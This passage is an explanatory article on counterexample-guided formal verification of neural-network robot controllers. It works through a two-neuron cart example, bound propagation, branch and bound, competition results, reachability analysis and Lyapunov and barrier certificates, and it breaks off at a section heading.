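# Counterexample-Guided Verification of Neural-Network Robot Controllers and the Reuse of Results Across Queries

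## What is being verified, and what counts as a counterexample?

Neural-network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network obeys a given rule. In robotics, the network is often a controller, which takes in the robot's position, speed or sensor data and outputs the next movement. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample, a situation in which the network would make the robot break the rule. Engineers can use counterexamples to retrain or repair the network. If the verifier proves instead that no counterexample exists, the rule holds for every situation in the range under study, including those that nobody thought to test.

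Such proofs are needed because engineers don't specify these controllers' behaviour directly. Training adjusts a large number of weights until the network performs well on examples, and a person can learn very little from reading the finished weights. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists two known faults of learned robot controllers among others: poor performance in unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to mislead the network. According to the survey, better reward functions and more demonstrations have so far failed to fix these faults.

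### Controller, dynamics and specification

The controller is a function that maps the robot's state, or its sensor readings, to an action. The dynamics describe how the state changes when the robot takes that action. Together they form a closed loop, because the new state determines the controller's next input.

A neural network can pass a check on its own and still fail when it controls a robot. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reproduces a description of the verification tool CORA that distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop verification. Open-loop verification concerns only the network's outputs. Closed-loop verification concerns the behaviour of a moving system that the network controls, such as a car that must keep a safe distance over some period. Most rules about robots are closed-loop. A command to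 move forward two metres is harmless in an open field but causes a collision in front of a wall, so checking the command alone can't show whether it is safe. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) argues that methods that examine a neural controller in isolation are inadequate when the specification concerns the whole system.

The specification is the rule in mathematical form. It is often impossible to write a complete one. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image. But people can write down particular things that a system must never do. A safety property says that the system never reaches a bad state. One of Albarghouthi's examples is a robot in a plant that must stay below certain speeds, to avoid endangering workers, and keep out of a dangerous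 area.

### Queries and their outcomes

Verifiers work on a narrower question, called a query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a query about a function f as a pair (X, Y), where X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of outputs, typically the undesired ones. The verifier tries to determine whether some x in X has f(x) in Y. It can find such an x, which is a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

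The literature labels the first two answers SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable). These labels confuse newcomers because the query describes a violation of the rule, so SAT means that a violation exists. Some authors also define Y the opposite way. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) uses Y for the set of permitted outputs, so a counterexample is an input whose output falls outside Y.

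A timeout leaves open whether the system is safe, so it earns no points under the scoring in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that produces it. This is fair because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A claim that no counterexample exists covers infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it.

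Engineers usually run a series of queries, each with a slightly smaller X than the last. Elsaleh and colleagues observe that existing verifiers typically start each query from scratch, discarding what earlier runs established.

### A cart and a wall

A very small robot is enough to make the definitions concrete. A cart stands at distance d from a wall, with d between 0.5 and 4 metres. At each step it moves forward by

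u(d) = ReLU(1.5d − 1) − ReLU(d − 2),

so its next distance is d' = d − u(d). The cart is unsafe if d' is below 0.5.

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common building blocks of neural networks, is the function max(0, z). The controller has two ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron is active when its input is zero or more, and it passes that input on. It is inactive when its input is negative, and it outputs zero. Verification researchers call this status the neuron's phase. Once the phases are fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula. In the cart, the first neuron switches phase at d = 2/3 and the second at d = 2, which divides the distance into three intervals, each with its own linear formula.

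| Distance d | First neuron | Second neuron | Move u(d) | Next distance d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2/3 | inactive | inactive | 0 | d |
| 2/3 to 2 | active | inactive | 1.5d − 1 | 1 − 0.5d |
| 2 to 4 | active | active | 0.5d + 1 | 0.5d − 1 |

In the first stretch, the cart stands still and stays safe. In the second, 1 − 0.5d is below 0.5 exactly when d is greater than 1. In the third, 0.5d − 1 is below 0.5 exactly when d is less than 3. Every d strictly between 1 and 3 is therefore a counterexample. The endpoints d = 1 and d = 3 are not, because they bring the cart to exactly 0.5, which the rule allows. The worst case is d = 2, where d' = 0 and the cart reaches the wall.

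As a query, this becomes f(d) = d − u(d), with X = [0.5, 4] and Y the set of all numbers below 0.5. Because f includes the subtraction, the query covers the closed loop, but only for one step.

Two neurons have four combinations of phases, but the fourth, with the first neuron inactive and the second active, cannot occur here because d would have to be both below 2/3 and at least 2. With n neurons there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids a steep growth in computation on the hardest cases. Most current verifiers use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and discards each case whose computed bounds exclude a violation.

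Counterexamples also differ in severity. Boetius and colleagues measure severity with a satisfaction function, which is negative when the output is unacceptable and zero or more otherwise. For the cart, we can use d' − 0.5. The rule holds only if the minimum of this function over X is not negative, but the minimum is −0.5, at d = 2. Boetius and colleagues call the input with the minimum value the most-violating counterexample. They call a verifier "optimal" if it always finds this input. An "early-exit" verifier stops at the first violation it finds, which might be d = 1.4, where d' = 0.3.

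### Inputs, trajectories and regions

The value d = 2 is a violating input, which is a single point of X that f sends into Y. A violating trajectory is a sequence of states, each following from the one before, that enters the forbidden set at some step. The trajectory from d = 2 is 2, 0, which enters the forbidden set on the first step. A cart that starts at d = 4 moves to 1, then to 0.5, and stays there, so its trajectory is safe.

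An input can pass a one-step query even if the trajectory from it later becomes unsafe. If the cart were allowed to start at d = 6, its first step would take it to 2, which is acceptable, but its second would take it to 0, where it hits the wall. Manganaris and colleagues accordingly state the verification of robot controllers as a claim about trajectories: from every initial state in some set, the controller produces a trajectory that satisfies the specification. This is much harder to establish, because determining which states a system can reach is undecidable in general. One way to avoid this problem is to use a certificate, a function of the state whose one-step conditions imply safety over time.

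A violating region is a set of inputs that all break the rule. For the cart, the full region is the open interval from 1 to 3. Most verifiers return a single point, such as d = 1.4, which does not show whether the fault extends over two metres or a tiny distance. Among the entrants that Kaulen and colleagues describe, NNV, from Vanderbilt University, can construct the complete set of counterexample inputs for a network when it runs an exact analysis. CORA computes an enclosure of the unsafe inputs and tightens it step by step. An enclosure can also contain safe inputs, so a point in it still needs checking before it counts as a counterexample.

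### Soundness, completeness and false alarms

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. The two properties are independent, and soundness is easier to achieve. A verifier can guarantee it by computing a range that contains every possible output, even if the range is wider than necessary.

Suppose the cart starts only between 3 and 4, where its true next distance lies between 0.5 and 1 and the rule holds. A program that bounds each term separately puts the first ReLU between 3.5 and 5 and the second between 1 and 2. The move then lies between 1.5 and 4, and the next distance between −1 and 2.5. The method is sound because this range contains every true value, so a proof based on it would be trustworthy. But the range also overlaps the forbidden set, so the method can't prove the rule even though it holds, which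 makes it incomplete. PyRAT, a French verifier in the 2025 contest, also starts from ranges that are too wide. According to its developers, it still reaches a definite answer on every ReLU network given enough time, using branch and bound among other techniques. The word "complete" is also used in different ways. Boetius and colleagues call a search program complete if it is guaranteed to find a counterexample whenever there is one.

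The apparent collision at −1 is a spurious counterexample, a violation that occurs in the approximation but not in the system. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates this with a traffic light. If an engineer merges green and yellow into one state, "go", the simplified light can stay on "go" forever and break the rule that red always returns, even though the real light cannot. Coarse simplifications tend to produce many such false alarms, so *NeuroAbs* (2026), a framework for checking chip designs, reduces each one to its relevant part before correcting the model.

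Rounding causes a subtler kind of false alarm, because specifications refer to exact numbers but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic. Earlier editions of the contest allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance. In the cart example, there is no counterexample with X = [0.5, 1], but if the tolerance stretches X by 0.0001, then d = 1.0001 gives d' = 0.49995, which violates the rule. One tool could prove the rule, another could refute it, and both would count as correct. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran each submitted input through a fixed reference version of the network and allowed no tolerance on the input set. A counterexample that met the output condition only to within 0.0001 still earned points, but it no longer counted against a tool that had proved the specification. They concede that the reference run is also rounded,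 so an input extremely close to the boundary may still be judged wrongly.

### What testing, falsification and verification establish

All three activities can reveal a violation, and a violation that recurs in the actual system is conclusive whichever method found it. The activities differ in what we can conclude when they find no violation.

Testing runs the system on a selection of cases, so a thousand passes establish the rule only for those thousand cases. On the cart, a random test fails four times in seven, so a tester would notice the fault at once. If the violating region were a millimetre wide, a thousand random tests would miss it about three times in four. Measures of test thoroughness do not rule out such a miss. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that input diversity and neuron activation give limited evidence that a system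 meets its requirements, particularly where failures stem from rare interactions.

Falsification is a directed search for a counterexample. A falsifier may, for example, change the input in small steps that each lower the satisfaction function. This works well on the cart from d = 3.5, because moving towards the wall lowers d' and the search soon finds a counterexample below 3. From d = 0.6, d' equals d, so the search moves down to 0.5, the edge of X, and stops without finding a counterexample, although every distance between 1 and 3 is a counterexample. Manganaris and colleagues stress that a falsifier's failure to find a counterexample does not guarantee that none exists. However, falsification needs fewer assumptions, and it can treat the controller and the robot as a black box. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, separate falsification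 from two statistical tasks for which a single counterexample is not enough, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure.

When no counterexample is found, only verification proves that none exists. The proof covers all of X, but it applies to a model. If the real cart's wheels slip, d' is no longer d − u(d), and the proof doesn't apply to that cart. *IDDMBSE* (2026), which sets out an engineering process for autonomous systems, argues more generally that formal model checking requires abstractions that quickly lose fidelity, and it combines proofs with experiments and monitoring during operation. Verifiers often try falsification first. NNV's entry in the 2025 contest simulated a fixed number of inputs and attempted a proof only if none of them broke the rule.

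### Three loops built on counterexamples

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) comes from hardware verification. A program checks a simplified model of a design, tests whether any counterexample it finds also occurs in the full design, and makes the model more exact if it does not. Clarke and colleagues, building on an earlier reduction method by Kurshan, needed three refinements to find a subtle error in a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which two existing model checkers had been unable to verify. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) comes from the automatic writing of programs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), uses one solver to complete an unfinished program so that it works on a few inputs, and a second to look for an input on which the completed program fails. That input is added to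 the set and the process repeats. The loop has to end because a finite program has finitely many inputs, but Boetius and colleagues note that this argument does not apply to neural networks with infinitely many. Counterexample-guided repair starts from an existing network and alternates between finding a counterexample and changing the weights so that the network handles every counterexample found so far and still does its job well. Boetius and colleagues credit the algorithm, in a similar form, to Goldberger and co-authors in 2020, and trace the broader practice of alternately finding and removing violations in neural networks to 2010.

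## How does a verifier find a counterexample or prove that none exists?

Verifiers usually try faster methods before slower ones. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the order their tool follows on a typical control problem. It first searches for a counterexample with a quick gradient method. If the search fails, it computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs in X, which are sometimes enough to prove the rule. If they aren't, it splits the query into smaller cases and repeats both steps on each.

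At each stage the tool works with one number, the margin, which is positive where the rule holds. For the cart, the margin is the satisfaction function d' − 0.5, and the rule also holds where it is exactly zero.

### Searching along the gradient

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from an input in X and steps in the direction that reduces the margin fastest. If the step leads outside X, PGD moves back to the nearest point in X (the "projection"). In the earlier cart example, such a search finds a counterexample starting from d = 3.5 but gets stuck at the edge of X starting from d = 0.6.

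A search that gets stuck can be restarted from another point. In the cart example, only starts below 2/3 get stuck, about one random start in 21, so a few restarts will almost certainly succeed. Li and colleagues search from a large batch of starting points in parallel.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 contest, runs PGD and computes bounds for the whole query but never splits it. Ladner and colleagues report that it found 1,007 counterexamples and completed 544 proofs, while the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, found 1,182 counterexamples and completed 1,982 proofs. On a small set of queries about safety certificates for control systems, SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the six safe cases. Most of the counterexamples that anyone found were therefore easy to find, and splitting helps mainly with proofs.

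### Bounding every output at once

A proof needs a certified lower bound, a number that the margin provably never falls below. For the whole cart query, bounding each term separately, as before, shows only that d' is at least 0.5 − 5 + 0 = −4.5, although its true minimum is 0. The bound is loose because the calculation combines the smallest d in one term with the largest d in another.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this error by keeping d in the formula. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above the function and one that never falls below it. If the neuron's input z ranges from l to u, the lines are:

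| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 (always inactive) | 0 | 0 |
| l ≥ 0 (always active) | z | z |
| l < 0 < u (phase unknown) | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | u(z − l)/(u − l) |

The lines match the ReLU exactly when its phase is known, so the verifier loses precision only at neurons that could be in either phase. It works backwards from the output, substituting a line for each ReLU. For a lower bound on the margin, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result is a linear function a·x + b that never exceeds the margin on X. If each input xᵢ ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest value of that function is

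Σ max(aᵢ, 0)·lᵢ + Σ min(aᵢ, 0)·uᵢ + b.

If this number is positive, the margin is positive everywhere in X, and the verifier has proved the rule. For a deeper network, the verifier also needs the range of each hidden neuron's input, which it can get by applying the same procedure to the layers before that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one such pass takes about as long as one backward pass in ordinary training.

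In the cart query, the first neuron's input ranges from −0.25 to 5 and the second's from −1.5 to 2, so both phases are unknown. The controller's formula subtracts the first ReLU from d and adds the second, which gives

d' ≥ d − (10d − 5)/7 + α(d − 2).

The lower bound depends on the choice of α. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give −1, but with α = 3/7 the terms in d cancel and the bound rises to −1/7. The "alpha" in alpha-beta-CROWN refers to this kind of tuning, which the tool performs by gradient ascent on all the neurons' lines together.

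### Why a failed bound does not prove a violation

A lower bound of −1/7 is below 0.5, so it can't prove the cart safe. It doesn't prove the cart unsafe either, because the straight lines allow combinations of values that the network never produces. With α = 0, for example, the formula is lowest at d = 4, where it gives a next distance of −1, so d = 4 is a candidate counterexample. But when the verifier runs the controller at d = 4, the cart moves forward 3 metres and stops at a distance of 1, which is safe. The candidate is spurious, although the cart has real counterexamples at other values of d.

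*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) includes this check in its description of branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for a case. If the bound is positive, the case is finished. If the bound is negative, the verifier runs the network on the candidate counterexample. It stops if the violation is real and splits the case if it is a false alarm.

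Running the network also catches ordinary software faults. In the 2026 contest, the organisers counted 955 answers from Agate, a new tool, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Its developer partly blamed a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out the counterexamples.

### Splitting and pruning

Splitting a case makes the bounds tighter. If the verifier splits on a ReLU's phase, it replaces two loose lines with one exact line in each of the two new cases. The cart's search tree is short:

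| Case | Distance d | Lower bound on d' | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole query | 0.5 to 4 | −1/7 | Split on the first neuron |
| First neuron inactive | 0.5 to 2/3 | 0.5 | Prune |
| First neuron active | 2/3 to 4 | 0 | Split on the second neuron |
| Both neurons active | 2 to 4 | 0, at d = 2 | Run the controller at d = 2 |
| First active, second inactive | 2/3 to 2 | Not needed | None |

If the first neuron is inactive, the cart stands still and its distance remains at least 0.5, so no violation is possible. The verifier then prunes the case, meaning it discards the case without splitting it further. The pruned combination is a conflict, and Elsaleh and colleagues carry such conflicts over to later queries.

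If the first neuron is active, only the second still needs approximate lines. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives a lower bound of 0, which is still too low to prove the rule. With both neurons active, d' equals 0.5d − 1 exactly and is lowest at d = 2. Running the controller there gives a move of 2 metres and a next distance of 0. The counterexample is real, so the search ends with one case unvisited. (In practice PGD would have settled this query before the first split.)

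With a small change to the rule, the same tree proves that no counterexample exists. Suppose the wall is padded, and the cart breaks the rule only if it presses more than 0.1 metres into the padding, so that d' is below −0.1. The cart never does this, but the bound for the whole query, −1/7, is too low to prove it. After one split, the two bounds are 0.5 and 0. Both are above −0.1, so the rule holds for every starting distance, and the verifier doesn't have to examine each combination of phases separately.

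The choice of neuron affects how much work remains. If the verifier had split on the second neuron first, the active case would have required d ≥ 2, which forces the first neuron to be active too. The verifier would then have reached d = 2 after one split. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, give another two-neuron example, in which splitting on one neuron immediately eliminates half the tree, while splitting on the other leaves both halves undecided. They used reinforcement learning to train programs that choose the splits in Marabou, a verifier that splits on ReLU phases. They tested these programs on networks from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Average verification time was 5.88% to 56.20% lower than with Marabou's existing rules, depending on the test setting. Each program took about two hours to train.

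The order in which the verifier visits the cases also matters, though mainly when a counterexample exists, because a proof has to cover every case regardless of order. Zhang and colleagues' method, Oliva, first visits the cases that seem most likely to contain a counterexample, based on how often the verifier has already split the case and how far its bound falls below zero. In their example, the first split produces cases with bounds of −1.8 and −2. Oliva explores the second and finds a counterexample after two fewer visits than the standard first-come order. On 690 image-classification queries, it was up to 25 times faster than existing approaches on one dataset and up to 80 times faster on the other. The gains were largest on queries that had a counterexample.

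Verifiers can also split the input region. Halving the cart's range gives 0.5 to 2.25 and 2.25 to 4. In the upper half both neurons are active, so the formula is exact, and its lowest point, d = 2.25, is a real counterexample with d' = 0.125. With several inputs, the verifier must choose which range to halve. Li and colleagues describe two rules. The first picks the widest range, and the second picks the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), because that input loosens the bound most. They usually prefer the second rule but say that it does not always help. Input splitting works well when a robot's state consists of a few numbers but poorly for camera images, since halving each of n inputs just once creates 2ⁿ boxes. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

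The same procedure can search for the worst violation instead of stopping at the first. Li and colleagues' tool has a minimisation mode that stores the lowest value found so far and discards every box whose certified lower bound is higher. On the cart, the search could start from d = 2.25 and continue towards d = 2. If time runs out, the true minimum lies between the lowest remaining bound and the lowest value found.

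### Exact solvers and GPU search

Older verifiers treat the query as a set of constraints and give it to an exact solver. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It handles the linear layers as equations and each ReLU as an either-or choice. Z3 and dReal are general-purpose SMT solvers, and Marabou is an SMT-based verifier built for neural networks. A mixed-integer solver instead gives each undecided ReLU a variable s that can be only 0 or 1. The ReLU's output y then has to satisfy

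y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·s and y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and setting s = 0 forces y = 0, so the encoding is exact. If the solver temporarily allows fractions for s, the upper limit on y becomes the same upper line that bound propagation uses.

Li and colleagues argue that these methods generally scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs). Bound propagation consists largely of matrix operations, which GPUs perform quickly. Their tool therefore computes looser bounds for each case but processes tens of thousands of cases at a time. It also handles sines, products and other smooth functions, whereas mixed-integer encodings of this kind require piecewise-linear ones. This helps considerably in robotics, because the controller and the equations of motion can go into a single formula.

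In practice the two approaches overlap. Marabou computes bounds at every node of its search tree. Alpha-beta-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver on some smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, combines the case analysis of SMT solvers with approximate bounds.

The contest results nonetheless favour GPU-based branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with one incorrect result. It was one of three tools that settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds each. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 main-track queries. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Marabou did not compete in 2026, so the results don't compare it directly with the leaders.

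In 2025 the developers of the leading tool added Clip-and-Verify, a pruning method that cuts away parts of a case that the linear bounds already exclude. In a description that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, the developers say it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half on Lyapunov functions, a type of stability certificate.

### Testing the verifiers

A verifier based on a sound algorithm can still contain programming errors, and contests catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. In 2023 Marabou reported proofs for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, and no entrant could refute any of them. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

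Zhou and colleagues built queries with known counterexamples that standard attacks miss. For each query, they picked a random point near the edge of the allowed input range and trained the network to misclassify it by a narrow margin while correctly classifying the other points that PGD generated. These aims conflict, because each round of training tends to undo earlier ones. In tests on one type of network, training against only the latest PGD attack left no hidden counterexamples, while training against the attacks of the last 100 or 300 rounds left several.

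They then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 PGD starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a collection of other attacks. They kept only the planted points that survived, 206 in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, these points lay on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs, on a scale where the original inputs ran from −1 to 1. A gradient search can easily step over such a thin violating region.

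Three of the four verifiers tested reported some of these unsafe cases as safe. The errors of alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT occurred in networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its average. Both tools computed their bounds with the same software library, which treated the distance between neighbouring windows as equal to their width and gave wrong bounds when the two differed. The library's developers have since fixed this. The 2023 version of Marabou made errors on one network with a smooth activation function and on both vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in its interaction with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but have not identified the cause. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither could handle the transformers.

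Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence than usual that a result is correct, because the shared library may have given both the same bug. The results on fully connected ReLU networks, the type most like a simple controller, are more encouraging for robotics because no tool returned an incorrect result on them.

Passing SoundnessBench is fairly weak evidence that a verifier is sound. The verifiers found few of the planted counterexamples within the 100-second limit, and a tool that always timed out would pass. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced faults into two verifiers. When they made the bounds too narrow, the benchmark exposed the fault only once the reduction reached 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool. When they made the verifiers skip new cases at random, it exposed the fault only once 38% to 45% of them were skipped. A bug that skipped a third of the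 cases could therefore have escaped notice, although Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that the benchmark works.

As a stronger safeguard, the verifier can write out its proof in a form that a separate program can check. Some verifiers already do this, and Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring such a proof whenever a contestant claims that no counterexample exists.

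## How can single-step queries establish safety for the robot's whole motion?

A verifier query checks one property of one function, but a robot repeats its control step thousands of times. The cart that starts 6 metres from the wall passes the query for its first step but hits the wall on its second. Engineers could verify two steps at once, or twenty, but any fixed number leaves later steps unverified. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) give the example of a cruise control in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. Its safety must not depend on the length of the trip.

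Checking the network's outputs alone does not help either. A verifier can prove from the network alone that the original controller never moves the cart more than 3 metres in one step, but from d = 2 the cart still reaches the wall. A useful limit must depend on the distance, allowing a move of at most d − 0.5. That limit comes from the equation of motion, d' = d − u, so it already relies on a model of the robot. Reachability analysis, certificates and logical envelopes include that model in the proof in different ways.

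### Reachability: following a set of states

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states and computes a set that contains every state the robot can occupy after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden set, the robot is safe for the steps computed.

The original cart starts between 3 and 4 metres from the wall. After one step it is between 0.5 and 1 metre away, and after two steps between 0.5 and 2/3 of a metre. The second range lies inside the first, so all later ranges must also lie inside the first, and two steps of calculation prove that the cart is safe at every later step. Most analyses don't find a range that lies inside an earlier one, and stop at a fixed time horizon.

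Robots move continuously between control decisions. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, account for this motion by alternating two calculations. When the controller reads the state, linear bound propagation encloses every action the network could choose. The second calculation encloses every path the robot could follow while holding any one of those actions until the next reading. The method stores each set as a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error.

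Exact sets are out of reach for most networks and nonlinear motions, so programs compute sets that are somewhat too large. Each step then starts from the enlarged set of the step before. A gentler cart controller shows how fast the excess can grow. It moves u(d) = ReLU(0.5d − 0.25), which is half the remaining distance to the 0.5-metre limit, so that d' = 0.5d + 0.25 and the cart never crosses the limit. Suppose it starts between 2 and 3 metres away, and a program bounds d and u(d) separately at each step:

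| Steps taken | True range of distances | Computed range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| 1 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 0.75 to 2.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 to 1.125 | −0.125 to 2.125 |
| 3 | 0.6875 to 0.8125 | −0.9375 to 2.125 |

After two steps the computed range includes a collision, although no starting distance leads to one. With each step, the true range halves, while the lower end of the computed range falls by about 0.8 metres.

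Linear bound propagation avoids this excess for the cart. With several state variables, though, the excess returns if the program replaces each set with a box, because the box contains combinations of position and speed that never occur together. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools of this kind usually convert their sets to intervals before they analyse the network. Shen and Chou's program keeps the linear relationships between variables throughout.

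Even so, the excess grows with time. Shen and Chou compared their computed sets for a quadrotor under neural control with sets they estimated from dense simulation. The computed volume was typically 1.9 times the simulated one at the standard horizon and 18.6 times at five times that horizon. Splitting the initial set into eight parts reduced the long-horizon ratio to 6.2. Both long-horizon ratios understate the excess because they leave out the runs in which the computed set became infinite, which were 42% of runs without splitting and 24% with it.

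Another remedy is to treat many steps as one function and bound that function directly, which gives tighter sets but takes more computation. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) does this for motions of 100 steps. It also found that network size matters a great deal. For a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without bound even though the actual trajectories stayed bounded. In the paper's solution, the large planner only proposes a path, and a small network with two hidden layers of eight neurons steers the robot along it. The verifier then analyses only the small network, the dynamics and that one path. For a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, the calculation took about 36 minutes for five seconds of flight.

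In reachability analysis, an overlap between the computed set and the forbidden set is only a candidate counterexample. A real counterexample is an initial state, together with any disturbances, from which a simulated trajectory enters the forbidden set. Nath and colleagues ran a million simulations of a quadcopter near an obstacle and found seven collisions, whereas the computed set overlapped the obstacle straight away. They present this as an advantage of reachability over sampling, but only the simulated collisions proved the danger real, because an overestimate of the reachable set could have produced the same overlap. When no simulation confirms an overlap, engineers can split the initial set and repeat the analysis, which takes more computation.

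### Certificates: one inequality at every state

With a certificate, the verifier can check an inequality about a single step, or a single instant, throughout a region instead of following the robot through time.

The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like a store of energy. It is zero at the state where the robot should come to rest and positive everywhere else. If g(x) is the state that follows x in the closed loop, the decrease condition is

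V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

In other words, V loses at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step. The condition only has to hold on a set S, which consists of the states in some box B where V is below a threshold ρ. This set usually has a curved boundary, and alpha-beta-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Demanding a decrease over the whole box would often fail even when the certificate is valid on S. Li and colleagues therefore have the verifier prove the following for every x in B:

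V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B.

For a state in S, V(x) is below ρ, so the part after "or else" must hold. The next state is then in B and its V is also below ρ, so it is in S too. By induction, every later state is in S, which is why a one-step query can give a guarantee with no time limit. If S contains no forbidden state, a robot that starts in S never reaches one. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the robot also approaches its resting state.

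For the gentler cart, V(d) = d − 0.5 works on the whole range from 0.5 to 4 metres. The controller halves V at every step, so κ = 0.5, and less than a thousandth of the original gap remains after ten steps.

A barrier function h is concerned only with safety. It is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. For a robot that moves continuously, with the controller and dynamics together giving the state's rate of change F(x), the barrier condition is

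∇h(x)·F(x) ≥ −α·h(x), for some α > 0, wherever h(x) ≥ 0.

The left side is the rate at which h changes as the robot moves. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but h must fall more and more slowly as it gets closer. At the edge, where h is zero, h cannot fall at all. In discrete steps, the corresponding condition is h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x), with α between 0 and 1.

The original cart shows how the two conditions differ. With V and h both equal to d − 0.5, neither function decreases at d = 0.6, because the cart stands still there. The barrier condition therefore holds at that point, but the Lyapunov condition fails because it requires V to decrease. This makes d = 0.6 a genuine counterexample to the Lyapunov condition, even though the cart is safe there.

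A counterexample to a certificate is a state where the inequality fails, but the robot does not necessarily crash from that state. The fault may lie in the controller or in the chosen function, so engineers can change either one, and some methods train both together.

The inequality must hold at every state in the region, because the robot could leave through a single state where it fails. Nath and colleagues tested a learned barrier function that overrides the controller when an action appears unsafe, and only 46.4% of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. They explain that training typically enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states. Li and colleagues also give a query for control barrier functions, but it proves only that some available action satisfies the condition at each state, not that the network chooses such an action.

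Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a certificate from the dynamics, so nobody has to guess one. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies it to controllers that receive an imperfect estimate of the state, for example from a camera. Let l(x) be a function that is positive outside the failure set and zero or less inside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value W(x, t) is the lowest l that the robot can reach between time t and the final time T, starting from state x, under the worst disturbances and sensing errors. With l = d − 0.5, the original cart at 6 metres has a value of 1.5 over one step and −0.5 over two, because the second step ends at the wall.

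For continuous motion, W solves

min{∂W/∂t + H, l(x) − W} = 0, with W(x, T) = l(x).

Here H is the lowest rate at which W can change through the robot's motion, again under the worst disturbances and errors. Lin and colleagues use this equation for a finite horizon. If W stops changing as the horizon grows, ∂W/∂t vanishes and the equation implies the invariance condition, which is that H ≥ 0 and W ≤ l at every state. Because H ≥ 0, no disturbance can reduce W along the robot's path, so W stays above zero if it starts there, and since W ≤ l, the robot then never enters the failure set.

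When the program can calculate H exactly, the worst-case disturbances and sensing errors form a concrete counterexample. Exact calculation is often too hard when the controller is a neural network, so Lin and colleagues use a network verifier to compute a set that contains every action the controller could take at each state, given all possible sensing errors. The resulting proof is still sound, but an apparent violation may depend on an action in this set that the network never takes.

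### Logical envelopes: reusing a proof about permitted actions

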